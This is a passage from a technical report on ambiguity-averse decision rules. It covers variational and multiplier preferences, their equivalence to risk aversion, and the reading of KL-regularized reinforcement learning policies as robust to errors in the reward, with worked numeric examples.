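Beyond that point, ordinary mean-variance preferences violate monotonicity. Take a policy that earns 0 under reading 1 and x under reading 2. Its mean-variance score is 0.2x − 0.004x², which peaks at 2.5 when x = 25 and falls to −2.4 at x = 60. An agent using this score would prefer a policy earning 0 under both readings to one earning 0 and 60. The variational rule with the same cost gives the same value up to x = 25, where nature's weight on reading 2 reaches zero, and the value stays at 2.5 for all larger x.

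The last row of the table covers an agent with several reference models. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* treats these as the models the agent takes seriously and penalizes distance from the nearest one. The figure of 1.69 comes from references that give reading 2 any weight between 0.1 and 0.3. Nature starts from the reference that is worst for the agent, here 0.3, and is penalized for moving further.

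A lower penalty means more ambiguity aversion. One agent is more ambiguity averse than another if, whenever it accepts an uncertain act over a constant one, the other agent does too. If the two agents share a utility function, this holds exactly when the first agent's penalty is no higher than the second's at any p, because a lower penalty reduces the value of uncertain acts and leaves constant acts unchanged. So between two multiplier agents with the same q, the one with the lower θ is more ambiguity averse.

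Two agents may also be impossible to rank by caution. At θ = 20, the agent with the chi-squared penalty values the bold policy at 4.40, more than the multiplier agent's 4.09, but it values the mirror image, (−10, 10), at −7.60, less than the multiplier agent's −7.30. Chi-squared penalizes moving all the weight to reading 2 more than relative entropy does, but penalizes moving it all to reading 1 less. So the choice of penalty determines which errors the agent guards against most, as well as how cautious it is overall.

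### Recovering the cost from choices

An observer could in principle work out the penalty in the theorem from choices, and the proof shows how. The original argument is split between two papers and uses abstract functional analysis. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2024) gives a proof that relies only on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates convex sets with a hyperplane.

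We first show that the agent ranks constant acts by expected utility. Suppose it is indifferent between constants x and y but strictly prefers an even mixture of x and z to an even mixture of y and z. By weak certainty independence, we can replace z with x, so the agent strictly prefers x to the even mixture of x and y. We can also replace z with y, so it strictly prefers that mixture to y. It therefore strictly prefers x to y, which contradicts the indifference. The standard expected utility theorem then gives u.

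Continuity implies that the agent likes each act f exactly as much as some constant act. Let I(u) be the utility of that constant act when f has utilities u. For the multiplier agent at θ = 20, I(10, −10) is 4.09. Weak certainty independence implies that adding k to the utility in every state adds k to I.

Uncertainty aversion then makes I concave. Take two utility vectors v and w and let r = I(w) − I(v). Adding r to v in every state makes the agent indifferent between the result and w, so a mixture of these two, with proportion a on the first, is worth at least I(w). That mixture is av + (1 − a)w with ar added in every state. Therefore

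I(av + (1 − a)w) ≥ I(w) − ar = aI(v) + (1 − a)I(w).

A concave function lies below a tangent plane at each point. Monotonicity means that the slopes of this plane are never negative, and adding k to every utility raises I by k, so the slopes sum to 1. They are therefore probabilities, and they are the ones Nature chooses for that act. Now define

c(p) = the largest value of I(u) − E_p[u] over all u.

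By construction, I(u) is at most E_p[u] + c(p) for every p, with equality at the tangent probabilities. That is the variational formula.

In the running example, the tangent at (10, −10) has slopes of about 0.60 and 0.40. With those slopes as weights, the policy's expected reward is 1.91, which is 2.18 below its value of 4.09. No other act has a larger gap, so c(0.60, 0.40) is 2.18, the same as Nature's penalty in the original table.

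When utility is bounded, as it is for agents whose rewards lie in a fixed range, choices do not fully determine the cost function. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, working paper 2014, journal article 2015) shows that the costs representing one preference lie between a smallest and a largest, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous function between these two represents the preference equally well. Ball derives the same result in a few lines. Lowering the cost never raises V, and the smallest and largest costs give the same V, so every cost between them does too.

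Suppose the available policies all have expected rewards between −10 and 10 under each reading. The gap between readings is then at most 20, so for the multiplier agent at θ = 20, Nature can multiply the odds by at most e in either direction. Its weight on reading 2 stays between about 0.08 and 0.40. Making the penalty infinite for every weight outside that range would not change any choice among these policies. Someone who had seen only these choices would therefore not know how the agent would react to a loss of 250.

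According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the smallest cost describes the agent's attitude to uncertainty and is the right one for comparing two agents when utility is bounded. The largest cost describes how much uncertainty the agent perceives. It is finite only on weights that can matter, here from 0.08 to 0.40. If one policy's expected reward is at least as high as another's throughout that range, the agent still prefers it after both are mixed with any third policy. The bold policy earns about 8.3 at one end of the range and 1.9 at the other, so its narrow advantage over the cautious policy is not guaranteed to hold after such mixing.

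### When everything gets better

The main objection to weak certainty independence is that it makes ambiguity aversion independent of how well off the agent is, so a uniform rise in utility cannot make a variational agent more willing to accept an uncertain act. Economists usually expect richer people to tolerate more risk, and Xue argues that they should also tolerate more uncertainty.

Her example is a variation on Ellsberg's urns. An urn holds 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red or black pays $100 if the ball drawn is that color, and the person also receives t dollars either way. A person might prefer the known odds of red when t is 0 but risk the bet on black when t is 10,000. Weak certainty independence rules out this switch if the person's utility is linear in money. If they strictly prefer red at one value of t, they prefer it at every value.

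The assumption of linear utility matters because someone with diminishing marginal utility could switch from red to black without violating the axiom. To that person, the $100 is worth less at higher values of t, and smaller stakes weaken the effect of an entropy-like penalty. The same switch would violate the axiom for an agent that maximizes reward, because its rewards are already in units of utility.

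Xue replaces the axiom with a weaker one. If the agent accepts an uncertain act over a constant one, it must still do so after the same improvement to both, but the improvement may also lead it to accept acts it previously refused. With the other axioms and unbounded utility, this is equivalent to each of three formulas. In the first, the agent uses the worst case within a certain distance of its best guesses, and the distance shrinks as its guaranteed utility rises. The second is a weighted average of the worst and best cases that puts less weight on the worst case when the baseline is higher. The third keeps the variational form, but the penalty on each p can rise with the expected utility under p. If ambiguity aversion does not vary with the baseline, all three describe ordinary variational preferences.

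Suppose an agent uses a relative-entropy radius of 0.109 at the usual payoffs and a radius of 0.01 when it is guaranteed about 100 more. At the usual payoffs, it chooses the cautious policy, as before. With 100 added to every payoff, the bold policy is worth about 104.8 and the cautious one 104, so the agent chooses the bold one.

Others have generalized the idea. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2017), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Aversion*, characterize how ambiguity attitudes change with wealth across a broad class of preferences. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) represents declining ambiguity aversion by letting the set of costs depend on the act, and gives a version of multiplier preferences whose penalty also varies with the act.

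For an agent with several candidate rewards, the objection depends on what the zero of the reward scale means. Designers often set this zero arbitrarily. If adding 100 to every candidate reward changes nothing about the task, it should not change the agent's policy, and weak certainty independence guarantees that it does not. Xue's agent, by contrast, would become bolder after this shift. But if the total measures a real reserve, such as fuel or money, an agent with plenty left may have good reason to take a chance it would otherwise refuse.

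Choices over time provide another argument for the axiom. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) studies recursive preferences, which value a plan by combining the present payoff with the value of what follows. It shows that recursive preferences that satisfy monotonicity and uncertainty aversion must be variational. An agent whose caution declines as its baseline rises must therefore give up recursivity, monotonicity or uncertainty aversion when it plans ahead.

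## The view that the penalty is risk aversion under another name

The multiplier rule can be described more simply, without Nature or doubt. The variational formula gives V(u) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)], which rises exactly when E_q[−exp(−u/θ)] does. A multiplier agent therefore ranks options like an expected-utility agent that fully believes q and has the utility function −exp(−u/θ). At θ = 20, the bold policy has an expected utility of −0.815 on this scale and the cautious policy −0.819, so the agent prefers the bold one by the same narrow margin as before.

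Risk aversion can also explain Nature's pessimistic weights. The slope of −exp(−u/θ) is proportional to exp(−u/θ), so an extra unit of reward matters more to the agent where its return is low. Multiplying each reference weight by this slope and rescaling gives 0.60 and 0.40 for the bold policy, exactly Nature's weights. An agent that trusts q but dislikes risk would therefore accept small side bets on reading 2 as though its probability were 0.40, and an observer who saw only those bets could mistake the agent's marginal utility for pessimism.

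Strzalecki describes two agents who make identical choices. The outcomes x are now amounts of money. One agent has the utility function u(x) = −exp(−x) and trusts q completely, so it appears risk-averse and free of doubt. The other has u(x) = x and θ = 1, so it appears risk-neutral and doubtful. But the doubtful agent's score is −log E_q[exp(−x)], which ranks every act in the same order as the risk-averse agent's E_q[−exp(−x)]. If a bet pays $1 or nothing in two equally likely states, both agents value it at 38 cents.

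The same problem arises for any expected-utility agent whose utility v is bounded above. Subtracting a large enough constant makes v negative everywhere, and then, for any finite θ, setting u = −θ log(−v) turns the same ranking into a multiplier preference with that θ. We therefore cannot tell from choices among ordinary acts how much of an agent's caution comes from doubt. In the same draft, Strzalecki points out that welfare assessments can differ between two descriptions of the same preferences, so a policy recommendation may depend on which description the economist chose.

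### The same equivalence over time

Jacobson and Whittle's result in control theory is an early case of this equivalence. Economists later found another in recursive utility, which separates a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. Suppose such a person has a discount factor δ, a relative risk aversion of γ, and an elasticity of 1 for substituting consumption between periods. After a change of variables, their value follows the multiplier rule's recursion, with the logarithm of consumption as each period's utility and

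θ = 1/((1 − δ)(γ − 1)).

For a given discount factor, θ here comes entirely from γ.

Recursive utility also involves a preference about when news arrives. Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, shows that the multiplier rule ties this preference to ambiguity aversion one to one. Take θ = 1, δ = 0.9 and an even-odds bet that gives a utility of 1 or 0 two periods from now. The bet is worth about 0.317 if the agent learns the result after one period, and 0.308 if the agent learns it after two. With early news, discounting shrinks the stakes before the penalty applies, and the penalty is proportionally milder on small stakes. Among the standard models of ambiguity aversion with ordinary discounting, only the maxmin rule implies indifference to timing. Strzalecki therefore urges caution when economists use ambiguity aversion to explain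 asset prices, since a preference for early news could explain many of the same facts.

### Gambles with known odds

The reply is to add choices in which the agent has no reason to doubt the probabilities, as in Daniel Ellsberg's two-urn example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn, where the proportions are known.

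In the Anscombe–Aumann setting, a draw from the known urn is a lottery, and the agent averages over it before applying any penalty. A draw from the unknown urn determines the state, so the penalty applies. Let a winning bet have a utility of 1 and a losing one 0, with θ = 1 and equal reference weights on the two colours. The known urn is then worth 0.5. For the unknown urn, Nature lowers the probability of winning to about 0.27 and pays a penalty of about 0.11, so the bet is worth

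−log(0.5 exp(−1) + 0.5) ≈ 0.38.

The two agents who were indistinguishable now behave differently.

| Bet paying $1 | Risk-averse agent: u(x) = −exp(−x), full trust | Doubtful agent: u(x) = x, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known urn | $0.38 | $0.50 |
| Unknown urn | $0.38 | $0.38 |

The known urn reveals u, and the gap between the urns then reveals θ. Strzalecki calls the extra aversion to unknown odds second-order risk aversion. The doubtful agent maximizes expected utility both when all the odds are known and when all are unknown, but the utility function is more sharply curved in the second case. The risk-aversion view is therefore correct within each kind of gamble but fails when the agent compares the two kinds.

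### The axiom behind the equivalence

Strzalecki's main theorem identifies which variational agents have such an expected-utility form by adding Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, the ranking of two acts does not depend on what they yield in states where they agree. If at least three separate events matter to the agent and a technical continuity condition holds, a variational preference satisfies the principle exactly when it is a multiplier preference. The reference weights are then unique, and θ is unique once the scale of u is fixed.

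The proof shows why the penalty is relative entropy. The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, implies that the agent ranks acts by Σ q(i) φ(u(i)) for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence implies that adding any constant k to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged. So φ(x + k) must represent the same preferences as φ(x), which requires φ(x + k) = a(k)φ(x) + b(k) with a(k) positive. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this equation for every k. Uncertainty aversion rules out exponentials that curve upwards, so φ is either linear, which gives expected utility, or −exp(−x/θ), which the variational formula converts into an entropy penalty. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had doubted that any behaviourally meaningful axiom would single out this penalty, and regarded it mainly as a convenient functional form.

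So no other variational penalty is equivalent to risk aversion, at least in this sense. For example, take the chi-squared penalty with θ = 20 and three equally likely candidate rewards. One policy earns 10, −10 and z under the three rewards, and another earns −2, −2 and z. The chi-squared agent prefers the second policy when z is 0 but the first when z is 20. A multiplier agent with the same θ prefers the second policy at every z. With the multiplier penalty, a designer comparing two policies can therefore ignore any candidate reward under which they do equally well.

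Under the same principle, the agent cannot treat some reference weights as better founded than others. Suppose the evidence firmly supports a weight of 1/3 on reading 1 but gives no guidance on how the rest divides between readings 2 and 3. Policy A earns 1 under reading 1 only, and policy B earns 1 under reading 2 only. Someone who distrusts the unknown split might choose A. If both policies also earned 1 under reading 3, the same person might choose B, since B would now have a firm 2/3 chance of success. Ellsberg's experiment with a single urn of three colours has this pattern. The maxmin rule produces it if the weight on reading 2 can be anything from 0 to 2/3, because A's worst-case value stays at 1/3 after the change while B's rises from 0 to 2/3.

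A multiplier agent with these three readings as its states cannot make both choices, because the change adds the same amount to both sums and so doesn't alter its preference between A and B. The version with several references can make both, because it takes the lowest value over a set of reference weights. At θ = 1, with the same range of weights, it values A at 0.24 and B at 0 before the change, and A at 0.24 and B at 0.55 after it.

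*Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) examines a related limit. An agent is probabilistically sophisticated if it cares only about how likely each outcome is, not about which events produce it. The multiplier agent has this property for bets on states if q can be divided into arbitrarily small probabilities. If a fair coin toss is part of the state, the agent distrusts the coin as much as everything else, and at θ = 1 it values an even bet on the coin at 0.38.

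Strzalecki proves that an agent cannot keep probabilistic sophistication and make an exception for the coin if it has variational preferences with unbounded utility and a standard continuity condition. If such an agent is probabilistically sophisticated and satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility for bets on even one uncertain event, it is an expected-utility agent throughout. An agent that trusts the coin but is cautious about its reward must therefore treat a 50% chance from the coin differently from a 50% chance from doubt.

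### Evidence from people and markets

Experiments have repeatedly found that people treat known and unknown odds differently. This supports ambiguity aversion in general, but not the multiplier form in particular, because most models of ambiguity aversion imply the same difference. Strzalecki proposes a way to measure θ from it but does not run the experiment. Testing the multiplier form itself would require varying the stakes. If doubling the prize raises its utility from 1 to 2, the gap between the urns should grow from 0.12 to about 0.43, whereas under the maxmin rule it would only double. Adding the same utility to every outcome should leave the gap unchanged. Another test would check whether choices among bets with unknown odds obey the sure-thing principle. The three-colour pattern counts against a multiplier agent on this test if the agent's states are the colours.

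The best-known application uses market data. Stocks have historically returned much more than safe assets, and in 2000 Thomas Tallarini showed that recursive utility could explain this if the typical consumer had a relative risk aversion of about 50. He assumed that log consumption follows a random walk with a constant average growth rate. At that level of risk aversion, a person facing an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of their consumption would give up almost 9% of it to avoid the gamble. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found risk aversion this high in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles, wages for risky work or spending on state lotteries.

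Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpret Tallarini's parameter as a measure of the consumer's doubt about the model of consumption growth. In QuantEcon's lecture based on the paper, also called *Doubts or Variability?*, consumption grows by 0.495% per quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the discount factor is 0.995. With these numbers, a γ of 50 corresponds to a θ of about 4.1. The worst-case model lowers average growth by 49 times the variance of the shocks, to about 0.37% per quarter. So a consumer with logarithmic utility, whose risk aversion is 1, can behave like Tallarini's extremely risk-averse one by planning for annual growth of about 1.5% instead of 2%.

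Whether that fear is reasonable depends on how easily it could be ruled out with the available data. With the 235 quarters in the sample, a likelihood-ratio test between the two growth rates would pick the wrong one about 3% of the time. Milder doubts are harder to reject but explain less of the excess return on stocks, which was about 0.25 per unit of volatility. A worst-case model with a 10% error rate corresponds to a γ of 34 and accounts for a ratio of about 0.17, while a 5% error rate corresponds to a γ of 44 and a ratio of about 0.22. Barillas and colleagues therefore claim only that plausible doubts come close to the required ratio. They also find that a fixed error rate gives almost the same asset prices in both of Tallarini's growth models, although each model needs a different level of risk aversion.

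The asset prices can't be used to distinguish the two interpretations, because both agents have identical preferences over these consumption plans. The case for interpreting the penalty as doubt about the odds rests on Lucas's evidence that people are less averse to familiar risks than the risk-aversion interpretation requires. This evidence is strongest for lotteries, where the odds are known. It is less helpful for portfolios, because an investor who doubts the odds should also invest unusually cautiously.

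The prices have different implications for welfare depending on whether γ measures risk aversion or doubt. By QuantEcon's formula for the consumer's value, someone with a γ of 50 would permanently give up about 11.5% of consumption to remove the θ adjustment. This is roughly the benefit of eliminating economic fluctuations if γ measures risk aversion, but the benefit of being able to trust the growth model if γ measures doubt. In the second case, eliminating known fluctuations would be worth only about 0.25% of consumption to a consumer with logarithmic utility.

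### Chance in outcomes and doubt about the reward

An artificial agent faces both kinds of uncertainty, because its actions have chance outcomes and it does not know which reward function is right. It can be neutral about chance and averse to doubt about the reward. The odds of the chance outcomes can be subjective, since Strzalecki's second theorem replaces the objective lottery with another subjective source of uncertainty. The agent averages over that source using its own beliefs and applies the entropy penalty only to the other source. This theorem assumes that each source can be divided finely, so it does not strictly cover a short list of candidate rewards, but the same formula can still be used for them.

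We can tell the two attitudes apart by comparing the bold policy with a gamble that earns 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2 under either reading. Both have the same overall distribution of returns under q, but the bold policy's risk comes from doubt about the reward, while the gamble's comes from chance. With θ = 20, the agent chooses between the bold policy and a certain 5, and separately between the gamble and a certain 5.

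| Agent | Value of the gamble | Value of the bold policy | Choices against a certain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected reward | 6 | 6 | Accepts both |
| Averse only to doubt about the reward | 6 | 4.09 | Accepts the gamble, refuses the bold policy |
| Averse to both, through one exponential transform | 4.09 | 4.09 | Refuses both |

If R is the return in a single run, the last two agents use different formulas:

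- Doubt only: −θ log Σ q(i) exp(−E[R | i]/θ)
- Both together: −θ log Σ q(i) E[exp(−R/θ) | i]

The second formula lets Nature change the odds of chance outcomes as well as the weights on the readings, with the same θ for both. This may be reasonable if the agent's model of its environment is also doubtful. But a designer may want to treat these doubts separately, and economists already distinguish between them. Hansen and Sargent (2010), for example, study a consumer who must choose a model and also fears that it is misspecified.

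Using one transform for everything makes the agent too cautious about noise that averages out. Suppose it can take 100 independent copies of the gamble or a certain payment of 4.2 in place of each. It values each gamble at 4.09, so it refuses them all, even though together they would earn at least as much as the certain payments about 99% of the time. Doubt about the reward does not average out. If the same reading is right in every episode, 100 episodes of the bold policy have a 20% chance of losing 1,000 in total. Raising θ to about 320 would make the agent value each gamble at 5.9, but it would also value a single use of the bold policy at 5.9 and lose most of its caution about the reward.

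An economist has to infer from people's choices which kind of uncertainty they dislike. The designer of an artificial agent can choose which kind the agent penalizes, but can easily use the wrong formula by accident. If a training procedure draws a candidate reward at random for each run and applies the exponential to that run's return, it penalizes ordinary noise as well as doubt about the reward. To penalize only doubt, it must average the returns separately for each candidate, then apply the exponential to those averages.

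## The view that a KL-regularized policy is already robust to reward errors

The agents discussed so far guard against a wrong reward only if someone supplies candidate rewards and reference weights. Most reinforcement learning agents have neither and learn from a single reward function, often with a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. Several papers argue that this penalty already gives some protection against errors in the reward, because maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to playing against an opponent who changes the reward.

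Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved the equivalence for a single decision. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version for sequences of decisions in which the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, covered convex penalties in general. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, deriving a penalty from a set of possible rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, connected these results and worked out which reward functions a KL penalty guards against. They think the question matters most when the reward is an estimate, such as one learned from human preferences.

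### From a policy penalty to a game

Consider a single choice of action. The agent picks a policy π, which gives each action a a probability π(a). Nature then subtracts Δr(a) from the reward of each action, leaving r'(a) = r(a) − Δr(a). A positive Δr(a) lowers the reward and a negative one raises it. Nature may make any changes that satisfy

Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/β) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all actions and the reference policy π0 gives each of them some probability. The claim is that, for every policy,

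E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0) = min over allowed Δr of E_π[r − Δr].

The proof reuses the variational formula. With its signs reversed, the formula makes β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] the largest value of E_π[Δr] − β KL(π||π0) that any policy can reach. So for every policy and every set of changes,

E_π[Δr] ≤ β KL(π||π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].

When Nature keeps to its constraint, the last term is zero or negative, so Nature cannot lower the agent's expected reward by more than the penalty. It can lower it by exactly that much with

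Δr(a) = β log( π(a) / π0(a) ).

These changes meet the constraint exactly, because the sum becomes Σ π(a) = 1, and their average under π is β KL(π||π0) by definition. They lower the rewards of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raise the rewards of actions it takes less often.

Ortega and Lee describe the same opponent with a penalty in place of the boundary. Nature may make any changes, but it must add Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/β) to the agent's score. Its best changes are then larger than under the boundary by β log β for every action, a constant that does not affect the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues remove the constant by setting the penalty to β(Σ π0(a) exp(Δr(a)/β) − 1), which is zero at Nature's best choice. With this penalty, every policy has the same value as under the boundary, whereas the multiplier and constraint rules gave the bold policy different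 values.

In KL regularization, the agent chooses the probabilities and incurs the relative-entropy penalty while Nature chooses the payoffs, whereas in the multiplier rule Nature chooses the probabilities and incurs the penalty. The agent's best attainable score is V* = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)], and replacing β with −θ gives the multiplier rule's value. Ortega and Lee observe that varying this one parameter produces the maximum, the average, the minimum and every value in between. When β is positive, the score is above the reference policy's average reward, while the multiplier rule's value is below the average under the reference weights.

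The best policy gives each action the probability π0(a) exp((r(a) − V*)/β). Substituting this into Nature's best response gives Δr(a) = r(a) − V*, so the perturbed reward is V* for every action. This makes the agent indifferent among its actions, as in a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The agent has no reason to change its policy, and if it did, Nature could exploit the change by choosing different rewards.

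### Two actions

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with a uniform reference policy over two actions, which earn rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The table gives the agent's best policy and Nature's response for their three penalty weights, converted to this report's notation.

| β | Best policy | Nature's changes Δr | Both rewards afterwards | Expected reward if r is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
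| 0.1 | (0.953, 0.047) | (0.064, −0.236) | 1.036 | 1.086 |
| 1 | (0.574, 0.426) | (0.139, −0.161) | 0.961 | 0.972 |
| 10 | (0.507, 0.493) | (0.149, −0.151) | 0.951 | 0.952 |

Suppose the agent instead always takes the first action, with β = 1. Because the agent never collects the second reward, Nature can raise it without limit and so lower the first by almost log 2, or 0.693, leaving the agent with about 0.407. If the agent randomizes, it collects part of any increase in the second reward, so Nature raises that reward less and can't lower the first as far.

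On a graph with the two rewards as axes, the allowed rewards fill the region above and to the right of a curve. The curve passes through the original rewards because they satisfy the constraint with equality. Nature's best choice against the optimal policy is the point where the curve meets the 45-degree line. The curve's slope there is minus the ratio of the agent's two action probabilities, or about −1.35 at β = 1. At β = 10 the curve is almost straight, and as β approaches zero it bends into a right angle.

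A suboptimal policy also has a worst-case reward, but that reward does not make the agent indifferent between actions. For example, if the agent copies the reference policy, Nature's best response is to leave the rewards unchanged. The first action then still has a higher reward, so the agent would gain by taking it more often.

### What the guarantee covers

Since the regularized value is a minimum over the allowed changes, the policy satisfies

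E_π[r'] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0)

for every reward r' in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of zero-shot generalization, meaning that the policy reaches the floor under a new reward without further training. For the best policy the floor is V*.

The policy can meet its guarantee and still earn much less than the best policy for the new reward. At β = 1, Nature may lower the first reward from 1.1 to 0.6 if it raises the second to at least 1.85. With the second reward at 1.85, the policy earns about 1.13, which is above its floor of 0.961. An agent that knew the new rewards would take the second action every time and earn 1.85.

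A more serious limit is that Nature cannot lower one reward without raising another. Suppose the designer has overrated the first action, which really earns 0.9, and the second reward is correct. Then Δr is (0.2, 0), and the sum in the constraint exceeds 1 for every β. The constraint therefore excludes this error, along with any other that makes some rewards too high and none too low. The policy trained at β = 1 earns 0.857 under the true rewards, which is below the supposed floor.

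The protection is also smallest for the actions the reference policy favours. No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the reward for action a can fall by at most β log(1/π0(a)). At β = 1, this limit is about 0.69 for an action the reference policy takes half the time and about 0.11 for one it takes 90% of the time.

The guarantee for the reference policy shows how much of the floor comes from the choice of set. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its expected reward under every allowed r' is at least as high as under the original r, i.e. E_π0[r'] ≥ E_π0[r]. In the example, an agent that copied the reference policy without any training would be guaranteed 0.95 against all three opponents in the table, and training at β = 1 raises the guarantee to 0.961.

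The inequality behind the proof also gives a weaker guarantee for rewards outside the set. For any changes Δr, let

k = β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)].

The policy then earns at least its regularized value minus k. When the first action is overrated by 0.2, k is about 0.105 at β = 1, so the lower bound falls to 0.856, slightly less than the 0.857 the policy actually earns.

The result is much less reassuring in the two-reading example. With an even reference policy and β = 6, an agent that trains on reading 1 alone is bold with probability 0.73, as before, and its regularized value is about 7.7. Reading 2 lowers the bold reward by 20 and raises no other reward, so it lies outside the set at every β. If reading 2 is right, the agent earns about −6.2 on average. The weaker guarantee holds, but its floor is −8.3. A multiplier agent accounts for this risk because reading 2 is among its candidates. Whether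 real reward errors are more like reading 2 or the changes that Nature may make is an empirical question.

### A larger set and a lower floor

A higher β gives Nature more freedom. The constraint is equivalent to β log E_π0[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 0. When β is small, the left-hand side is close to the largest decrease in any reward, so Nature can hardly lower any reward. As β grows, the left-hand side falls towards the average decrease under the reference policy. In the limit, Nature can make any changes that leave the reference policy's average reward at least as high as before. The set of allowed changes at each β contains the sets for all lower β.

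A larger set also lets Nature choose a worse reward. The floor V* is close to 1.1 when β is near zero and falls towards 0.95, the reference policy's average, as β rises. The next table gives each policy's lowest expected reward over each of the three sets.

| Rewards that Nature may choose | Policy trained at β = 0.1 | Policy trained at β = 1 | Policy trained at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for β = 0.1 | 1.036 | 0.971 | 0.952 |
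| Set for β = 1 | 0.583 | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Set for β = 10 | −3.937 | 0.861 | 0.951 |

Each policy has the highest floor in the row for its own set. The policy trained at β = 0.1 does best if Nature has little power, but very badly if it has a lot. Brekelmans and colleagues describe more heavily regularized policies as more robust, which is right in the sense that their floors fall less from one set to the next. But when the agent's reward is nearly correct, more regularization lowers expected reward, by 0.134 in this example when β goes from 0.1 to 10.

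### Every convex penalty has an opponent

The argument also applies to penalties other than relative entropy. Ortega and Lee point out that the same transformation turns each penalty on the policy into an opponent, Nature, with its own penalty for changing the reward. If the policy has no penalty, Nature cannot change the reward at all. If the policy has the quadratic risk penalty of Markowitz's portfolio theory, Nature's penalty is quadratic in its changes. Husain and colleagues contrast their result with Eysenbach and Levine's on this point, because their own result also applies to other policy penalties and to some forms of imitation learning that have no reward function.

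The choice of penalty affects the set's shape as well as its size. Brekelmans and colleagues study the α-divergences, a family that includes relative entropy and also gives the chi-squared penalty, (β/2) Σ (π(a) − π0(a))²/π0(a), which has the same form as the penalty behind mean-variance preferences. With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the best policy under their chi-squared formulas always takes the first action. Nature lowers that action's reward to 1.05 and raises the other's to 0.95, so the agent strictly prefers the action it takes and is no longer indifferent. This cannot happen with a KL penalty, because the agent then gives some probability to every action that the reference policy takes.

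Convex duality supplies an opponent for any convex penalty, so finding one is not evidence that the designer chose a sensible penalty. The case for calling the policy robust has to rest on which rewards are in the set and how high the floor is. An observer also cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which opponent it guards against. Multiplying the rewards and β by ten leaves the policy at (0.574, 0.426) but makes Nature's changes ten times as large. Using a different α-divergence can also assign a different worst case to the same policy.

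Ortega and Lee began with a different account, in which the penalty describes limited computing power. The agent starts from its prior policy and searches for the best action, but runs out of resources before finding it. To an outside observer, it appears to maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty. They regard the game as an equivalent description and suggest using whichever version is easier to solve. The objective can also be read as Bayesian inference with π0 as the prior. All of these accounts fit the mathematics, so the equivalence alone does not show that a designer who adds a KL penalty is expressing doubt about the reward.

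### Many decisions

When the agent makes a series of decisions, its policy π(a|s) gives a probability for each action a in each state s. It pays the KL penalty in every state that it visits. Nature changes the reward of each action in each state, subject to the earlier constraint within every state:

Σ π0(a|s) exp(Δr(a,s)/β) ≤ 1.

Its worst-case changes are β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), as before. To find the agent's best response, let δ be the discount factor and let V*(s) be the regularized value of starting in state s. The value of taking action a first is Q*(a,s) = r(a,s) + δ E[V*(s')], where s' is the next state, and

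V*(s) = β log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q*(a,s)/β).

At the optimum, nature changes each immediate reward by the action's advantage, Q*(a,s) − V*(s), which is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the state's value. The changes therefore depend on later consequences, even though nature can change only immediate rewards.

In a small example with β = 1 and no discounting, the agent can stop for a reward of 0.9, or continue for no immediate reward and then choose between rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform reference policy, that later choice is worth 0.961, so the start is worth log(0.5 exp(0.9) + 0.5 exp(0.961)), or about 0.931. Nature changes the reward to 0.931 for stopping, −0.030 for continuing, and 0.961 for either later action, so every route totals 0.931. In general, the changed reward is V*(s) − δ E[V*(s')], and the expected discounted sum of these terms equals the value of the starting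 state, whichever actions the agent takes.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the multi-step game with a small grid world in which the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the goal, Nature lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. A strongly regularized agent moves fairly randomly and can withstand large changes, but its regularized value is lower. With weak regularization, the agent heads almost straight for the goal, and Nature can change the rewards only slightly. The experiment shows what the theory implies for policies trained in the usual way, but it does not involve an independently chosen wrong reward.

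If the constraint must hold in every state, the set of rewards does not depend on the policy, although the worst reward in the set does. The guarantee also holds for a larger set, in which the constraint applies only on average over the states the policy visits. Eysenbach and Levine define their set this way, so it changes with the policy. Suppose the reward is badly wrong in one room. If the policy never enters that room, the true reward can still be in the set. But training can change the policy into one that enters the room often, and the guarantee may then no longer cover the true reward.

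Some algorithms apply the penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, instead of to its choices within each state. Nature then faces one constraint across all states, so it can lower a reward in one state by raising a reward in another. Husain and colleagues derive the worst case for both kinds of penalty from the values of states. Brekelmans and colleagues show that for α-divergence penalties, this worst case matches the one derived from the policy when the agent and nature both play optimally.

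### Entropy or divergence

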